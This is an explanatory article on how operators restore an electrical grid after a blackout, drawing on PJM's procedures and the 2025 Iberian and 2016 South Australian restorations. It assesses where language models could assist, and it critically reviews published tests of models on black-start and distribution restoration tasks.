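# Language model assistance in restoring an electrical grid after a blackout

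## How a blackout is reversed and where a language model could help

A blackout is a loss of electricity supply over an area, which may be a few streets or several countries. Restoration means bringing a grid, or part of one, back into service. It usually takes hours because a grid cannot be switched back on all at once. Most large power stations need electricity to start. A steam station's pumps, fans and fuel equipment, for example, may use a tenth of its capacity, and they normally draw this power from the grid, which is down. Generation also has to match demand from second to second, so operators, the people at the control desks, cannot reconnect a city faster than the running stations can supply it. They therefore rebuild the grid piece by piece, starting from whatever small part can run on its own.

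Control-room staff work from a restoration plan, an approved document that sets out the order and limits of the steps. In North America, *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires the plan to identify the power stations that can start unaided, the lines that carry their power to other stations, and the voltage and frequency limits that apply during restoration. No one can know in advance which equipment will be out of action. When conditions differ from the studied case, PJM's *Manual 36* (2026) leaves it to the professional judgment of the staff on shift to change the plan. (PJM is a system operator, an organisation that runs a transmission grid, and covers all or part of thirteen US states and Washington, D.C.) A language model, an AI system trained on text, might help when the plan doesn't match the actual grid by suggesting a next step, supplying a value or giving a warning.

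### The stages, and what can undo them

The first job is to find out what is still live. PJM's *System Restoration* (2020), a course for operators, puts checking communications with PJM, neighbouring grids, power stations and substations before everything else. Operators normally see the grid through SCADA, the system that brings measurements into the control room and sends switching commands out. After a collapse, SCADA delivers a flood of alarms and loses contact with some substations, and some of the data that still arrives may be wrong. PJM warns that the switch positions on the screen do not show which equipment is fit for use, and relies on field crews to confirm this. The state estimator, a program that reconciles the measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, does not work in a partial or complete blackout, so the security analysis that runs on its output fails too. Operators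 therefore begin a restoration without much of their usual automatic checking, and any software that offers them guidance starts from the same unreliable data.

Next, a station makes a black start, starting without supply from the surrounding grid. Hydroelectric stations do this well because they need little more than the power to open a gate and magnetise the generator. Gas turbines with a diesel starter and some large batteries can do it too. PJM plans for some of these units to fail by allocating at least two to each transmission zone that has critical load and sizing the total at 110% of that load.

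The black-start station then sends power along a cranking path, the chain of lines and substations that leads to the next station. This can raise the voltage dangerously, because a transmission line behaves like a long capacitor and produces reactive power, which does no useful work but raises or lowers voltage. A nearly empty line has too little load to absorb the reactive power, so the voltage climbs, most of all at the far end, and can damage equipment or trip the line. By PJM's figures, a 500 kV line produces about 1.7 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per mile, a 230 kV overhead line 0.3, and a 230 kV underground cable between 5 and 15.

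PJM turns this into a rule of thumb for cases where nobody has a detailed study to hand: at least 20 MW of load and 30 MW of generating capacity for every mile of live 500 kV line. One exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide, gives an island (an energised part of the grid running separately from the rest) with 15 miles of 500 kV line already live, 3,000 MW of capacity and 1,760 MW of load. How much more line may the operator energise? The capacity would support 100 miles and the load only 88, so the load decides, and after subtracting the 15 live miles the answer is 73. Anyone who forgets the subtraction gets 88, which looks just as reasonable. The exercise also puts the voltage at 515 kV, while PJM wants the sending end at 475 kV or lower before the line goes in, so even the correct length is safe only after somebody has brought the voltage down. (The rule carries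 a safety factor of two, so the island would quite possibly survive this particular slip.)

Transformers along the path can also cause trouble. When an operator energises one, its iron core can saturate and briefly draw several times the normal current. A strong grid absorbs this inrush, but in a small island it can pull down and distort the voltage, and protective relays may trip the line as if it had a fault. PJM has operators energise 500 kV lines and transformers separately, and recommends switches that close at a favourable point of the voltage wave. *System Restoration and Black Start* (2025), a brief from ISON, a network of system operators, reports that battery restarts became more reliable with this point-on-wave switching in trials by SP Energy Networks, which owns the distribution grid in southern Scotland.

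Once power reaches other stations, they can start too, but at very different speeds. PJM allows about ten minutes for a small combustion turbine, up to an hour for a large one, between 1 and 20 hours for most steam units and at least 24 hours for a nuclear unit. A unit that has just started also needs load, because it runs unsteadily below some minimum output. Operators therefore reconnect some customers very early, mainly to steady the generators and hold down the line voltage.

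Each block of load slows the generators until their governors, the controllers that open the steam, fuel or water valves, raise the power to match. The frequency dips, and if it falls to about 57.5 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the island collapses. Under PJM's rule, a steam unit can pick up 5% of its rating at once, a hydro unit 15% and a combustion turbine 25%, so a mixed fleet of 800 MW may be able to pick up only about 130 MW at once. Operators raise the frequency slightly above 60 Hz before each block and try to stay between 59.75 and 61 Hz.

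The size of a block is uncertain. After a long outage, every refrigerator, heater and air conditioner on a street switches on together, and demand returns well above its level before the blackout, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. The last reading in the control room's records is therefore lower than the load the operator is about to connect. The choice of block also matters because some feeders carry relays that disconnect them automatically at low frequency. These relays are useful on a healthy grid, but in a young island a modest dip in frequency can trip several feeders at once, and the sudden loss of load makes the generators overspeed. PJM therefore advises against restoring these feeders until ordinary load pickup no longer pulls the frequency down to the relays' settings.

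By this time several islands may be running, and joining them makes each one sturdier. Before closing the breaker between two islands, operators must synchronise them by matching their voltage, frequency and phase angle (each side's position in its alternating cycle). If the two sides are out of step, large currents surge across the breaker and force them together. PJM warns of serious equipment damage and the possible shutdown of one or both areas, and forbids any attempt without a synchroscope, an instrument that displays the angle, or a relay that checks it. Preferably, operators adjust the smaller island to match the larger. They must first confirm that each island can hold its own voltage and frequency, and that the joined system will have enough reserve to survive the loss of its largest source.

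Utilities reconnect the remaining customers as generation allows. If a neighbouring utility asks for cranking power, a utility with a stable island provides it before reconnecting more of its own customers. *Distribution feeder and critical load blackstart and restoration using inverter based resources* finds the same priority in the guidelines of other system operators. Capacitor banks, which raise voltage, stay off until about 40% of the load has returned.

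### Why hours count

Backup supplies drain while all this goes on. PJM gives planning figures for several of them.

| What runs down, or must happen in time | PJM's figure |
|---|---|
| Backup supply at a generating station | at least 2 hours |
| Gas-insulated (SF6) circuit breakers without outside power | normally inoperable after 1 to 6 hours |
| Off-site power for nuclear stations | target of 4 hours |
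| Substation batteries | at least 8 hours |
| Backup for leased telecommunications | 8 hours or longer |
| Fuel for black-start units | 16 hours of running, or less if the plan says so |
| Backup supply at a control centre | at least 24 hours |

The substation batteries matter most to the control room because they power the relays, the breaker controls and the link to SCADA. A common design standard sizes them for eight hours with one full operation of each device, so repeated switching leaves less reserve. When the batteries fail, an operator can no longer see or switch that substation from the control room, and a crew has to drive there. Some breakers fail before the batteries do, because the gas inside them cools and loses pressure without heating. Operators therefore restore power to key substations partly to keep the later steps possible.

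Power stations get harder to restart as they cool. PJM gives priority for cranking power to hot units that can return within four hours. A steam unit that is not restarted in time may need most of a day, leaving less generation than the plan assumed for expanding the island. Nuclear stations also need outside power early, to run the equipment that keeps the shut-down reactor safe. PJM does not count on nuclear units to restore customers, and expects one to take 24 to 48 hours to return even after an orderly shutdown.

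PJM's standard definition of critical load covers power for restarting hot generating units, supply to nuclear stations and the electric compressors of the gas network. It does not include hospitals, which run on their own generators for as long as the fuel lasts. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts can also run for only a limited time without grid power, and operators need them because PJM relies most on voice communication during a restoration.

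Operators have to balance speed against caution. If a step collapses an island, they lose time repeating it and start again with less charge in the batteries and colder boilers. But the batteries also drain while operators spend an hour checking every step.

### Three different jobs called restoration

Operators don't need a black start if a neighbouring grid is still running. They can close a tie line and restore power from that grid, often energizing the high-voltage backbone first and then the lower-voltage lines. This is much easier because the large grid keeps the frequency nearly steady even when operators reconnect a block of load that would collapse a small island. When a utility ties to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that spans most of the eastern United States and Canada, PJM lets it stop calculating the reserve against a sudden frequency drop and skip nine items on the interconnection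 checklist. High voltage on unloaded lines remains a concern, and the method needs a strong live source, as Energy Central's *Power system restoration after blackout*, a practitioner's post, points out. PJM tells its members to look for such a tie as early as possible, but since the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, it has written its plan as if no neighbour could help.

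A utility may restore its grid from black-start stations by building one core island and extending it, or by growing several islands and joining them. *Dominion's Blackstart Restoration Plan Study* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Virginia utility Dominion checked its planned paths in advance for voltages outside the limits and for overloaded lines and generators. Dominion used power-flow calculations, which compute the steady voltages and line loadings for a given state of the grid. A black start can also begin at the regional level, for example from a mid-sized pumped-storage plant. Voltage is then easier to control because the lower-voltage lines involve less reactive power (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2020).

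Both of these concern the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry bulk power over distance. Far more outages happen in the distribution networks that run from substations to buildings. For example, a storm may bring down a line while the rest of the grid keeps running. Crews isolate the damaged section, operators close switches to feed the healthy sections from another direction, and crews then repair the line. The operator has to keep voltages and line loadings within limits and decide whom to reconnect first, but usually doesn't have to keep an island running, hold its frequency or match phase angles.

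Most published tests of language models involve this kind of work or simulations of it. A good result is evidence that a model can choose which switches to operate within voltage and loading limits. It is weak evidence that the model can handle a black start, where a step that looks fine in a steady-state calculation can still fail within seconds because of inrush current or a dip in frequency.

### What software already does

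Computer help with restoration predates language models. Rule-based expert systems encode experienced operators' knowledge as if–then rules, such as "if this line is unavailable, try that one". They are easy to inspect but bad at situations that nobody wrote a rule for. In optimisation, an engineer instead specifies an objective and the limits, and a solver searches for the best plan within those limits.

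A typical example is the choice of a cranking path, on which researchers have worked since the 1980s. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimisation and Comprehensive Evaluation of Alternative Energising Paths for Power System Restoration*, treat the grid as a map of substations joined by lines and look for the set of lines that reaches the target stations with the least charging:

$$\min \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}\, z_{ij}$$

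Here $Q_{ij}$ is the reactive power that the line between $i$ and $j$ produces, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the path uses that line and 0 if it does not. The total then has to stay below a fraction of what the running generators can absorb:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}\, z_{ij} < K \sum_{r} Q_r^{\max}, \qquad K < 1$$

A separate power-flow calculation checks the voltages, and another check limits how many lines lie between the live zone and any target. A fault may have knocked out part of the best path, so Li and colleagues then solve the problem again, requiring the new path to leave out at least one line of the old one. Repeating this yields a ranked list of alternatives. They tested the method on a standard 39-node test grid and on the southern Hebei grid in China.

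This is an exact calculation with checkable limits, which no text generator offers. The field is still developing. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) adds the frequency nadir, the lowest frequency reached after a disturbance, to the limits a plan must meet. Great Britain's system operator, NESO, plans a Restoration Decision Support Tool that, according to ISON, will recommend routes to restore, estimate restoration times by region in real time and propose how islands should grow and join. ISON's description mentions no language model.

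According to *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), many optimisation methods give no plain-language reasons for choosing one plan over others, which limits their use by operators. Getting usable input is arguably a bigger problem. A solver needs a clean list of which lines and stations are available, but after a blackout, crews and plant staff report this information to the control room by telephone, in pieces. A language model is much better suited than an if–then rule to turning these reports into data for a solver.

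### What a language model adds

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Training on very large collections of writing makes these predictions good enough to answer technical questions, summarise documents and write programs. *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Majumder, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions that matter for power engineers. With retrieval, separate software finds relevant passages in a set of documents, such as the restoration plan, and the model writes its answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. With tool use, the model sends a task to other software, such as a power-flow program, and reports the result.

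A model that uses tools need not do the physics itself, but it must call the right calculation. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) tests this step with 2,000 requests for grid analysis, each paired with a reference program and a known numerical answer. The paper also notes that models running on a vendor's servers usually fail utilities' requirements, because grid data would leave the utility's control. In a blackout, the connection to a distant data centre may also be down, which is another reason to prefer a model on local machines with backup power.

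Majumder and colleagues also point out that a language model's output is probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that an answer is correct, and that it generally comes without an estimate of its uncertainty. In their experiments, small changes in wording led to different answers and different programs. They tested GPT models available in 2024, whose error rates are a poor guide to those of 2026 models. Newer models' answers still can't be guaranteed, however, and a grid has hard limits. They concluded that specialised physics-based tools remain indispensable and that the model should assist alongside them.

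*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) follows that division of labour. The task is to bring back grid sensors after a disaster so that the control room can see the network again. An optimiser computes each step, and OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini explains the step and answers follow-up questions. An operator can ask which zones still need more work and learn that they are zones 0 and 2. The design lowers the risk that the model invents a restoration step, but it does less to prevent wrong explanations. The optimiser chose the step because it scored best under the limits, while the model bases its explanation on the optimiser's output, so it may give a fluent reason that fits the output but is wrong.

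### Four levels of delegation

How much harm a wrong answer can do depends heavily on how much the operator has delegated to the model, which we can divide into four levels.

At the lowest level of assistance, the model looks up information. An operator who is about to join two islands asks which substations on the tie line have a synchroscope, and the model returns the passage from the restoration plan. The operator can read the source and still makes every decision. An error can do harm, because someone will act immediately on a voltage limit copied from the wrong page, but the operator can check the answer in seconds if the model shows where the passage came from.

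The next use is drafting, where the model writes a document that a person corrects and issues. During a restoration, PJM requires utilities to report their generation and load every hour, and a model could draft these reports from the control-room log. It could also draft a switching order, the written sequence of breakers to open and close. A switching order needs far more care than an hourly report.

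At the third level the model recommends the next step, for example "energise the line to the gas station, then pick up 20 MW at the substation beside it". *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) works at this level, though its model recommends switching actions for a running grid rather than steps in a restoration. The model lists the actions in a fixed format, which ordinary grid software can verify before anyone carries them out. In a stricter arrangement, ordinary software first computes a feasible-action list, the steps that are currently permissible, and the model may only choose from it. Either way, the operator now has to judge the model's choice, perhaps within two minutes.

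At the fourth level, the model itself sends commands through SCADA, such as an instruction to close a breaker, without a person approving that step. The sensor-recovery and switching papers do not go this far. Power grids have long relied on some automatic action. The relays that shed load at low frequency act within a fraction of a second, and no operator could replace them. Unlike a language model, though, a relay acts on a setting that can be inspected. Engineers have chosen, written down and tested that setting, and the relay does the same thing every time the frequency crosses it.

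## Past restorations and present use in control rooms

The grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 even though its low-frequency relays followed their settings. Engineers had chosen those settings for a shortage of generation, which pulls the frequency down, but the problem that day was high voltage. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, each disconnection pushed it higher, and the frequency fell only near the end. By then, the relays probably made things slightly worse when they disconnected customers, by reducing the load on the lines. According to the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the automatic defences were large enough but did not fit this kind of event.

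Restoration plans also rely on assumptions, mostly about which stations will start and which equipment operators can still monitor and switch from the control room. Some of these assumptions failed in Spain and Portugal, and some had failed in South Australia on 28 September 2016. Any guidance, whether from a colleague or a program, would have had to account for those failures.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

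The blackout began at 12:33. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the web page of the official European inquiry, ranks it as the most severe in Europe for over twenty years. (ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission system operators.)

Spain's restoration plan covers seven zones and relies on hydroelectric stations that can make a black start. The strategy also counts on supply from France and Morocco. The Spanish government's chronology gives these main events:

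| Time | Event in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Voltage arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Voltage arrives from Morocco, with 100 MW of support |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnected, 31 MW at Irún |
| 13:35 | Voltage arrives from France at Vic, in Catalonia |
| about 14:34 | Southern island restarts from Morocco after an unexpected disconnection |
| 14:46 | All nuclear stations confirm that they have outside power |
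| 15:14 | First thermal generating unit connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join the main islands in five steps |
| 21:20 | 13 thermal units connected |
| 23:32 | 21 thermal units connected |
| 03:09 | 31 thermal units connected |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand restored |
| 14:36 | Operators lower the system's status from emergency to alert |

The nuclear stations had outside power after two hours and 13 minutes, well inside the four hours that PJM uses as a planning target. Foreign connections explain much of the early speed. Of the three main islands, the Basque and Catalan ones drew power from France and the southern one from Morocco. Hydroelectric stations started further islands in the Duero valley, Galicia and Asturias–Cantabria, which operators later joined to the others. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, describes the same order for Spain, with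 the interconnections first and black starts as a complement. Much of the Spanish restoration was therefore easier than a black start, because operators could rebuild from neighbouring grids that still had power.

The black starts went less well. Spanish government investigators found that several stations required to start without outside power could not do so stably. These stations joined the grid only after voltage reached them from another island, usually one tied to a foreign grid, which slowed the building of the high-voltage skeleton. The trade journal Power Peak Digest reports that some first attempts failed outright and some lines tripped repeatedly, although eight black-start islands were running by 15:30.

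A station that starts but runs unstably is arguably harder to plan around than one that never starts. Once someone reports it as running, the next step in the plan is to send its power along the cranking path. If the station then drops out, everything connected to it goes dark again. Guidance would need to track how long each source had held its voltage and frequency, and under what load, because a yes-or-no entry for "started" would hide the problem. The southern island raises a similar difficulty. It had been live since 13:04 but then lost power, and a summary made from the early messages would have kept showing it as live until somebody corrected the record.

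### Steps that nobody could carry out from the desk

Several distribution companies reported that they couldn't switch some of their substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to connect load. Crews had to drive out and switch them by hand. The published account does not establish the cause, but exhausted substation batteries or a broken data link could have this effect.

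Control centres also had telecommunications problems with crews in the field and, in at least one case, the system operator's control centre had them with those of the distributors. A substation crew may be the only people who know a switch's position, so when the control room loses contact with them, it loses information as well as time. The Spanish regulator CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) calls for the system operator and the distributors to coordinate their decisions more closely in exceptional situations.

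A step can therefore be electrically sound and permitted, yet impossible to carry out for the next hour. A list of feasible actions computed only from voltages and line loadings would still include it. The list would also need to account for whether remote control works at that substation and, if it doesn't, how far away the nearest crew is. Distance matters more in thinly populated areas, where, the Spanish investigators noted, the same demand is spread over more substations that are further apart.

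Even conventional automation came back in stages. At 00:06 operators restarted the peninsula's shared regulation, an automatic system that adjusts the output of power stations to keep generation and demand in balance. One company took part at first, and three more had joined by 01:16. Operators had therefore balanced the grid without this system for more than eleven hours. They also limited output from renewables, cogeneration and waste plants until 07:03. A recommendation to reconnect a large block of load might be reasonable with normal automatic regulation but reckless without it, so guidance has to account for which automatic systems are running as well as which power stations.

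### When is a city "restored"?

The chronology also shows that a simple status word can be ambiguous. The Spanish government distinguishes between a transmission substation regaining voltage, the release of capacity there in blocks, and the connection of customers up to the released capacity. These steps can be hours apart. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, had energised every substation on its transmission grid by 04:00, but it reported that 99.95% of demand was restored at 07:00. Some distribution companies reported reconnecting their last customers only around midday.

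Two entries give different times for the return of Madrid's supply. The first says that all of it was restored at 00:30. In the second, at 12:15, a company reports that it has now restored all of its supply in Madrid. Both may be correct, for example if the first refers to the bulk supply and the second to one distributor's last few customers, but the public version leaves the company's name blank. The inquiry also gives slightly different times for when half of the demand was back. The text gives 22:30, while the chronology lists it after an entry for 23:32.

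This affects the lowest level of delegation, looking things up. If an operator asks whether Madrid is back and the software returns the 00:30 entry, quoted correctly and with its source, the operator could still misjudge how much load the city was drawing. Showing the source would help only if the operator had time to look for the second entry.

### Portugal's six hours alone

Portugal's restoration was closer to a true black start. Its system operator, REN, used the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro to restore parts of Greater Porto. According to the trade outlet Enlit, the Castelo de Bode station, with some help from Spanish connections, then allowed supply to return further south. The first voltage from Spain arrived at 18:36 over a 220 kV line, so for six hours Portugal had only its own stations to work with. The whole Portuguese transmission grid was restored by 00:22, less than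 twelve hours after the collapse.

One of the later connections between the countries shows why operators cannot rely on a map of the grid. At 21:39 they tried to close the second 400 kV line between Cartelle and Lindoso, but a faulty circuit breaker at Cartelle prevented it. They closed the line about five hours later, at 02:37. The chronology contains no earlier warning of the fault, so the attempt itself may have exposed it.

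The 400 kV line from Brovales to Alqueva was already out of service for maintenance when the blackout struck. The people responsible for the work had to hand the line back before anyone could energise it, and operators did not close it until 13:39 the next day. An open line waiting for power and an open line under maintenance can look alike on a diagram. Confusing them is far more dangerous than misjudging a block of load, because people may be working on the conductors. A language model advising operators would therefore need the maintenance records, and would have to treat an unexplained open line as unavailable until a person with authority over the work had cleared it.

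### How good the Iberian record is

The public record shows what happened much more clearly than who noticed it. The Spanish inquiry depended on voluntary cooperation. When the committee asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their information, one agreed and 57 sent no express permission, which is why so many names are missing. Gouverneur reports that the European panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, reconstructed the events from public data within two weeks and warned that some of the published information might be wrong.

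We know that black-start stations failed, but we mostly can't tell whether staff at the station, the system operator or a neighbouring control room noticed each failure first, or how many minutes passed before everyone else knew. That delay matters a lot for judging guidance, because a model that gets a correct report late will give the same bad advice as one that gets a wrong report.

The inquiries agree on the main weak points. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a summary of the European panel's final report, mentions black-start units that failed to start and communication problems among distributors and large grid users. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) groups its recommendations on restoration under black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. According to the trade outlet Digital Substation, one proposed measure is a compulsory black-start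 test every three years and after any significant change to a station's voltage regulator or protection.

### South Australia, September 2016

A test every three years might not have caught the black-start failures in South Australia. Storm damage to transmission lines there caused a loss of generation, and the sudden extra flow tripped the state's main link to Victoria, blacking out the state at 16:18. AEMO, the Australian system operator, had contracts with two black-start suppliers. AEMO (2016) acknowledged soon afterwards that both had difficulties, caused by two separate faults, even though both had passed their tests earlier that year.

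Under AEMO's restart plan, one of the contracted stations would help restart the large Torrens Island power station near Adelaide while Victoria supplied power over the main link. At 17:23, after checking the state of the grid and the safety of the public and its staff, AEMO directed ElectraNet, which owns the state's transmission grid, to energise the route from Victoria to Adelaide. The first customers had power again at about 19:00. By midnight, utilities had restored 80% to 90% of the load, which AEMO counted as all that could be restored that night.

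The contracted station at Quarantine failed to perform its role in the restart. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's estimate that, had it worked, Torrens Island would have got clearance to restart about an hour earlier. The delay was moderate because the link to Victoria was available. Without that link, the same fault would have left the plan depending on the second supplier, which also had a fault.

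PJM requires at least two black-start units for each zone with critical load, which protects against the failure of one unit. The blackout in South Australia shows the limit of this protection. If two stations each have a 10% probability of failing, and they fail independently, both will fail in 1% of cases. The probability is higher if the same storm can damage both. InDaily reports that the energy company ENGIE blamed rain, lightning and wind for faults in two of its generators during the blackout. The company later weatherproofed a transformer's terminal box and adjusted the settings of a third generator. A planning program, or a language model reading the restoration plan, would have found two contracted suppliers with recent successful tests, but no information about their actual condition during the blackout.

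The AER's *Black System Event Compliance Report* finds no specific breach of the rules in the restoration. It does find breaches of five clauses before the blackout and during the suspension of the electricity market, including a failure to take all reasonable steps to stay informed of abnormal conditions. The AER also records AEMO's position that it did not call on the station at Mintaro for restart services and would not have done so that day. A restoration can therefore comply with the rules even when its black-start sources fail, so compliance is only weak evidence that the next restoration will go to plan.

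In parts of the north, fallen transmission towers soon became a bigger constraint than the order of switching steps, and crews had to put up temporary towers. ElectraNet could not meet the state's full demand again until the late evening of 12 October, two weeks after the blackout. Better advice to control room operators could have done little to shorten the delay caused by the fallen towers.

The Spanish and South Australian restorations both depended on a neighbouring grid that was still live. PJM plans for the harder case of restoring power without such help, and Portugal's first six hours are a closer precedent for that.

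### AI tools for the control room

Neither the published Spanish account of the restoration nor the European panel's briefing slides mention a language model. The panel did want more automation, but for voltage control. In the minutes before the collapse, operators were still manually switching shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, and ENTSO-E concluded that manual switching took too long for them to connect the rest. The fix is equipment that reacts to measured voltage within seconds, which leaves no role for a language model that drafts advice for a person to read.

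For ordinary operation, CAISO, California's system operator, has worked on applying AI to outage reports, which list unavailable equipment for the control room. This use of AI would help operators look up information, which is the lowest level of delegation. A similar task matters in a restoration, when operators must determine which equipment is fit for use, as with the Cartelle breaker and the Brovales–Alqueva line. But outage reports arrive in writing through an established process, whereas information in a restoration arrives in pieces by telephone, and some faults, like the one at Cartelle, are discovered only when somebody tries the switch.

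TenneT, which runs transmission grids in the Netherlands and Germany, has gone further with GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to relieve congestion (lines that would otherwise carry too much power). People decide whether to follow the recommendations. GridOptions uses AI but is not a language model, so we can learn little from its record about the errors a language model would make. It does show that a control room may be willing to consider recommendations from software. But the tool works on a connected grid whose state operators know fairly well, which they don't after a blackout.

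eGridGPT, a concept from the US laboratory NREL, centres on a language model that would help operators work out what to do. Simulations would check its suggestions, and a person would make the decision. This is the third level, recommending the next step. The check is only as accurate as the grid state in the simulation. A simulation that assumed a stable black-start station, a working breaker at Cartelle and remote control at every substation could have approved steps that the operators could not have carried out on 28 April.

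## Tests of language models on simulated restoration

Utilities cannot black out a real grid to test a language model, so researchers have used exam questions and simulated outages. In the simulations, the model starts with a correct description of the grid, which the operators in Spain and South Australia did not have.

### Exam questions on black start

*ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on general power engineering, dispatch (deciding how much each power station produces), grid monitoring and black start. It scored their answers from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including factuality, logic and stability. On the black-start questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 8.39 for factuality, 8.84 for logic and 9.03 for stability. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was highly reliable in emergencies where little data is available.

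The scores don't support that conclusion. "Stability" measures how similar a model's answers remain when the question contains typing errors, different units or irrelevant extra text, not how stable the grid is. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that recommended the same wrong line every time would do very well. Factuality is closer to what an operator cares about, but 8.39 out of 10 isn't an error rate. The missing 1.61 points could reflect a few imprecise terms or include a sequence of steps that collapses an island.

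GPT-4 also helped to set and mark the exam. Students with a background in power systems chose the source material, and the team used GPT-4, with some manual editing, to turn it into questions. Two GPT-4 instances then marked most of the answers, and a person decided the mark only if the two marks differed by more than a set threshold. This procedure catches random marking errors but is much worse at catching errors that both markers share, and two copies of one model share many. An error in GPT-4's knowledge of black start could appear in the reference answer and again in the answer being tested, and both markers could then mark it correct. For questions with simulation data, ordinary programs produced the results to be scored, which is a more independent check, though GPT-4 also prepared the programs' input.

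A later run of the same exam gave noticeably different stability scores. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, report a stability score of 8.65 for GPT-4 on black start, and 8.86 on grid monitoring, where the first paper reports 6.16. The logic scores for both subjects match the first paper's to two decimal places. On black start, GPT-4's lead in stability over the older GPT-3.5 shrinks from 1.58 points to 0.10. The two teams overlap, but the definition of stability may have changed. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the percentage of answers that stay the same, while the first paper scores how similar the answers are. Whatever the cause, a utility can learn very little from a measure that can move by more than two points between papers.

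### A model tuned for dispatch

Cheng and colleagues used the exam to test GAIA, a model they built to advise dispatchers without controlling any equipment. They further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 160,000 question-and-answer pairs, 85% of them about dispatch tasks. For the black-start examples, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies its best solutions so far, to find an order for restarting the generators. They then used a shortest-path calculation to order the buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. They ran both methods on standard test grids with 14 to 118 buses and turned the results into text.

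GAIA therefore learned black start by imitating the output of ordinary software, so we shouldn't expect it to produce better sequences than that software. Cheng and colleagues leave a numerical comparison with conventional methods to future work. On black start, the largest version scored 8.31 for factuality, up from 6.10 for the untuned Llama 2 and almost level with GPT-4. Its logic score rose only from 7.53 to 7.66, while GPT-4 scored 8.84. In the middle-sized version, logic fell from 7.00 to 6.93 and stability from 7.72 to 7.12. The training seems to have taught GAIA facts, or perhaps the kind of answer that scores well on the exam, more than it taught reasoning about the order of steps, which is where most of the difficulty in a restoration lies.

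In their most informative test, which they did not score, Cheng and colleagues tried GAIA on rare events, including the unexpected failure of an important black-start unit and a loss of communication between parts of the grid. GAIA eventually produced a correct new plan, but the delay could have prolonged the outage. They don't report how long the delay was. Black-start stations failed in both Spain and South Australia, so such failures are an ordinary case for a restoration tool, even if they were rare in the training data. Outside restoration, when a large generator dropped out, GAIA suggested adjustments that did not fully allow for how fast the frequency was falling.

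### Choosing crews from a catalogue

Newer designs give the model a narrower job. Warrier, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LARA*, simulate a distribution network after a disaster has broken several lines. The utility has two repair crews and one or two mobile power sources, which can supply a cut-off part of the network until their energy runs out. Somebody has to decide where each crew and each source goes first. The goal is to maximise

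$$\sum_{t} \sum_{n \in L_t} P_n W_n$$

where $L_t$ is the set of loads that have power at step $t$, $P_n$ is the demand of load $n$, and $W_n$ is its priority from 1 to 10. Each step lasts five minutes. A load that comes back early counts again in every later step, so the order matters as well as the finishing time.

Software first tabulates the travel time, repair time and estimated benefit for each crew and fault. For each power source, it lists the groups of loads that the source can supply within its limits. The model, usually Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then proposes three plans using only options from these tables. A short simulation scores the plans, and the software carries out the best one until a crew or source needs a new job. The software also operates the switches, each time closing the one that restores the most weighted load without creating a loop. Warrier and colleagues did not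 give this task to the model because every extra switch doubles the number of combinations, and they do not think a language model can search them reliably.

The researchers compared LARA with an optimiser, a reinforcement learning program (trained by trial and error on the same network) and a simple rule that sends each crew to the nearest fault. The scores are percentages of what the optimiser achieved.

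| Method | Score, 13 nodes | Steps to full supply, 13 nodes | Score, 33 nodes | Steps to full supply, 33 nodes | Time per decision, 33 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | 95.6% | 8.3 | 113.0% | 12.1 | 18 seconds |
| Optimiser | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 14.6 | 59 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 6.5 | 75.2% | 22.5 | 0.5 seconds |
| Nearest-fault rule | 58.2% | 12.9 | 15.0% | 29.6 | under 1 second |

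On the small network there's little reason to use LARA for the planning itself. The optimiser takes about five seconds per decision, as LARA does, but scores higher and restores power to everyone in about 22 minutes instead of 41. Warrier and colleagues attribute LARA's slower finish to the goal, which rewards supplying important loads early. That may explain why LARA outscores reinforcement learning despite finishing later, but it doesn't explain why the optimiser, which had the same goal, scored higher than LARA and finished sooner.

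The results on the larger network are better evidence for LARA. The optimiser had an hour for each decision but proved its plan optimal in only one of ten scenarios, so LARA's 113% is a comparison with mostly unfinished searches. But an operator who needs a decision every five minutes can't wait for the search to finish, and LARA answered in 18 seconds, which gave it a real advantage over this particular optimiser in these ten scenarios.

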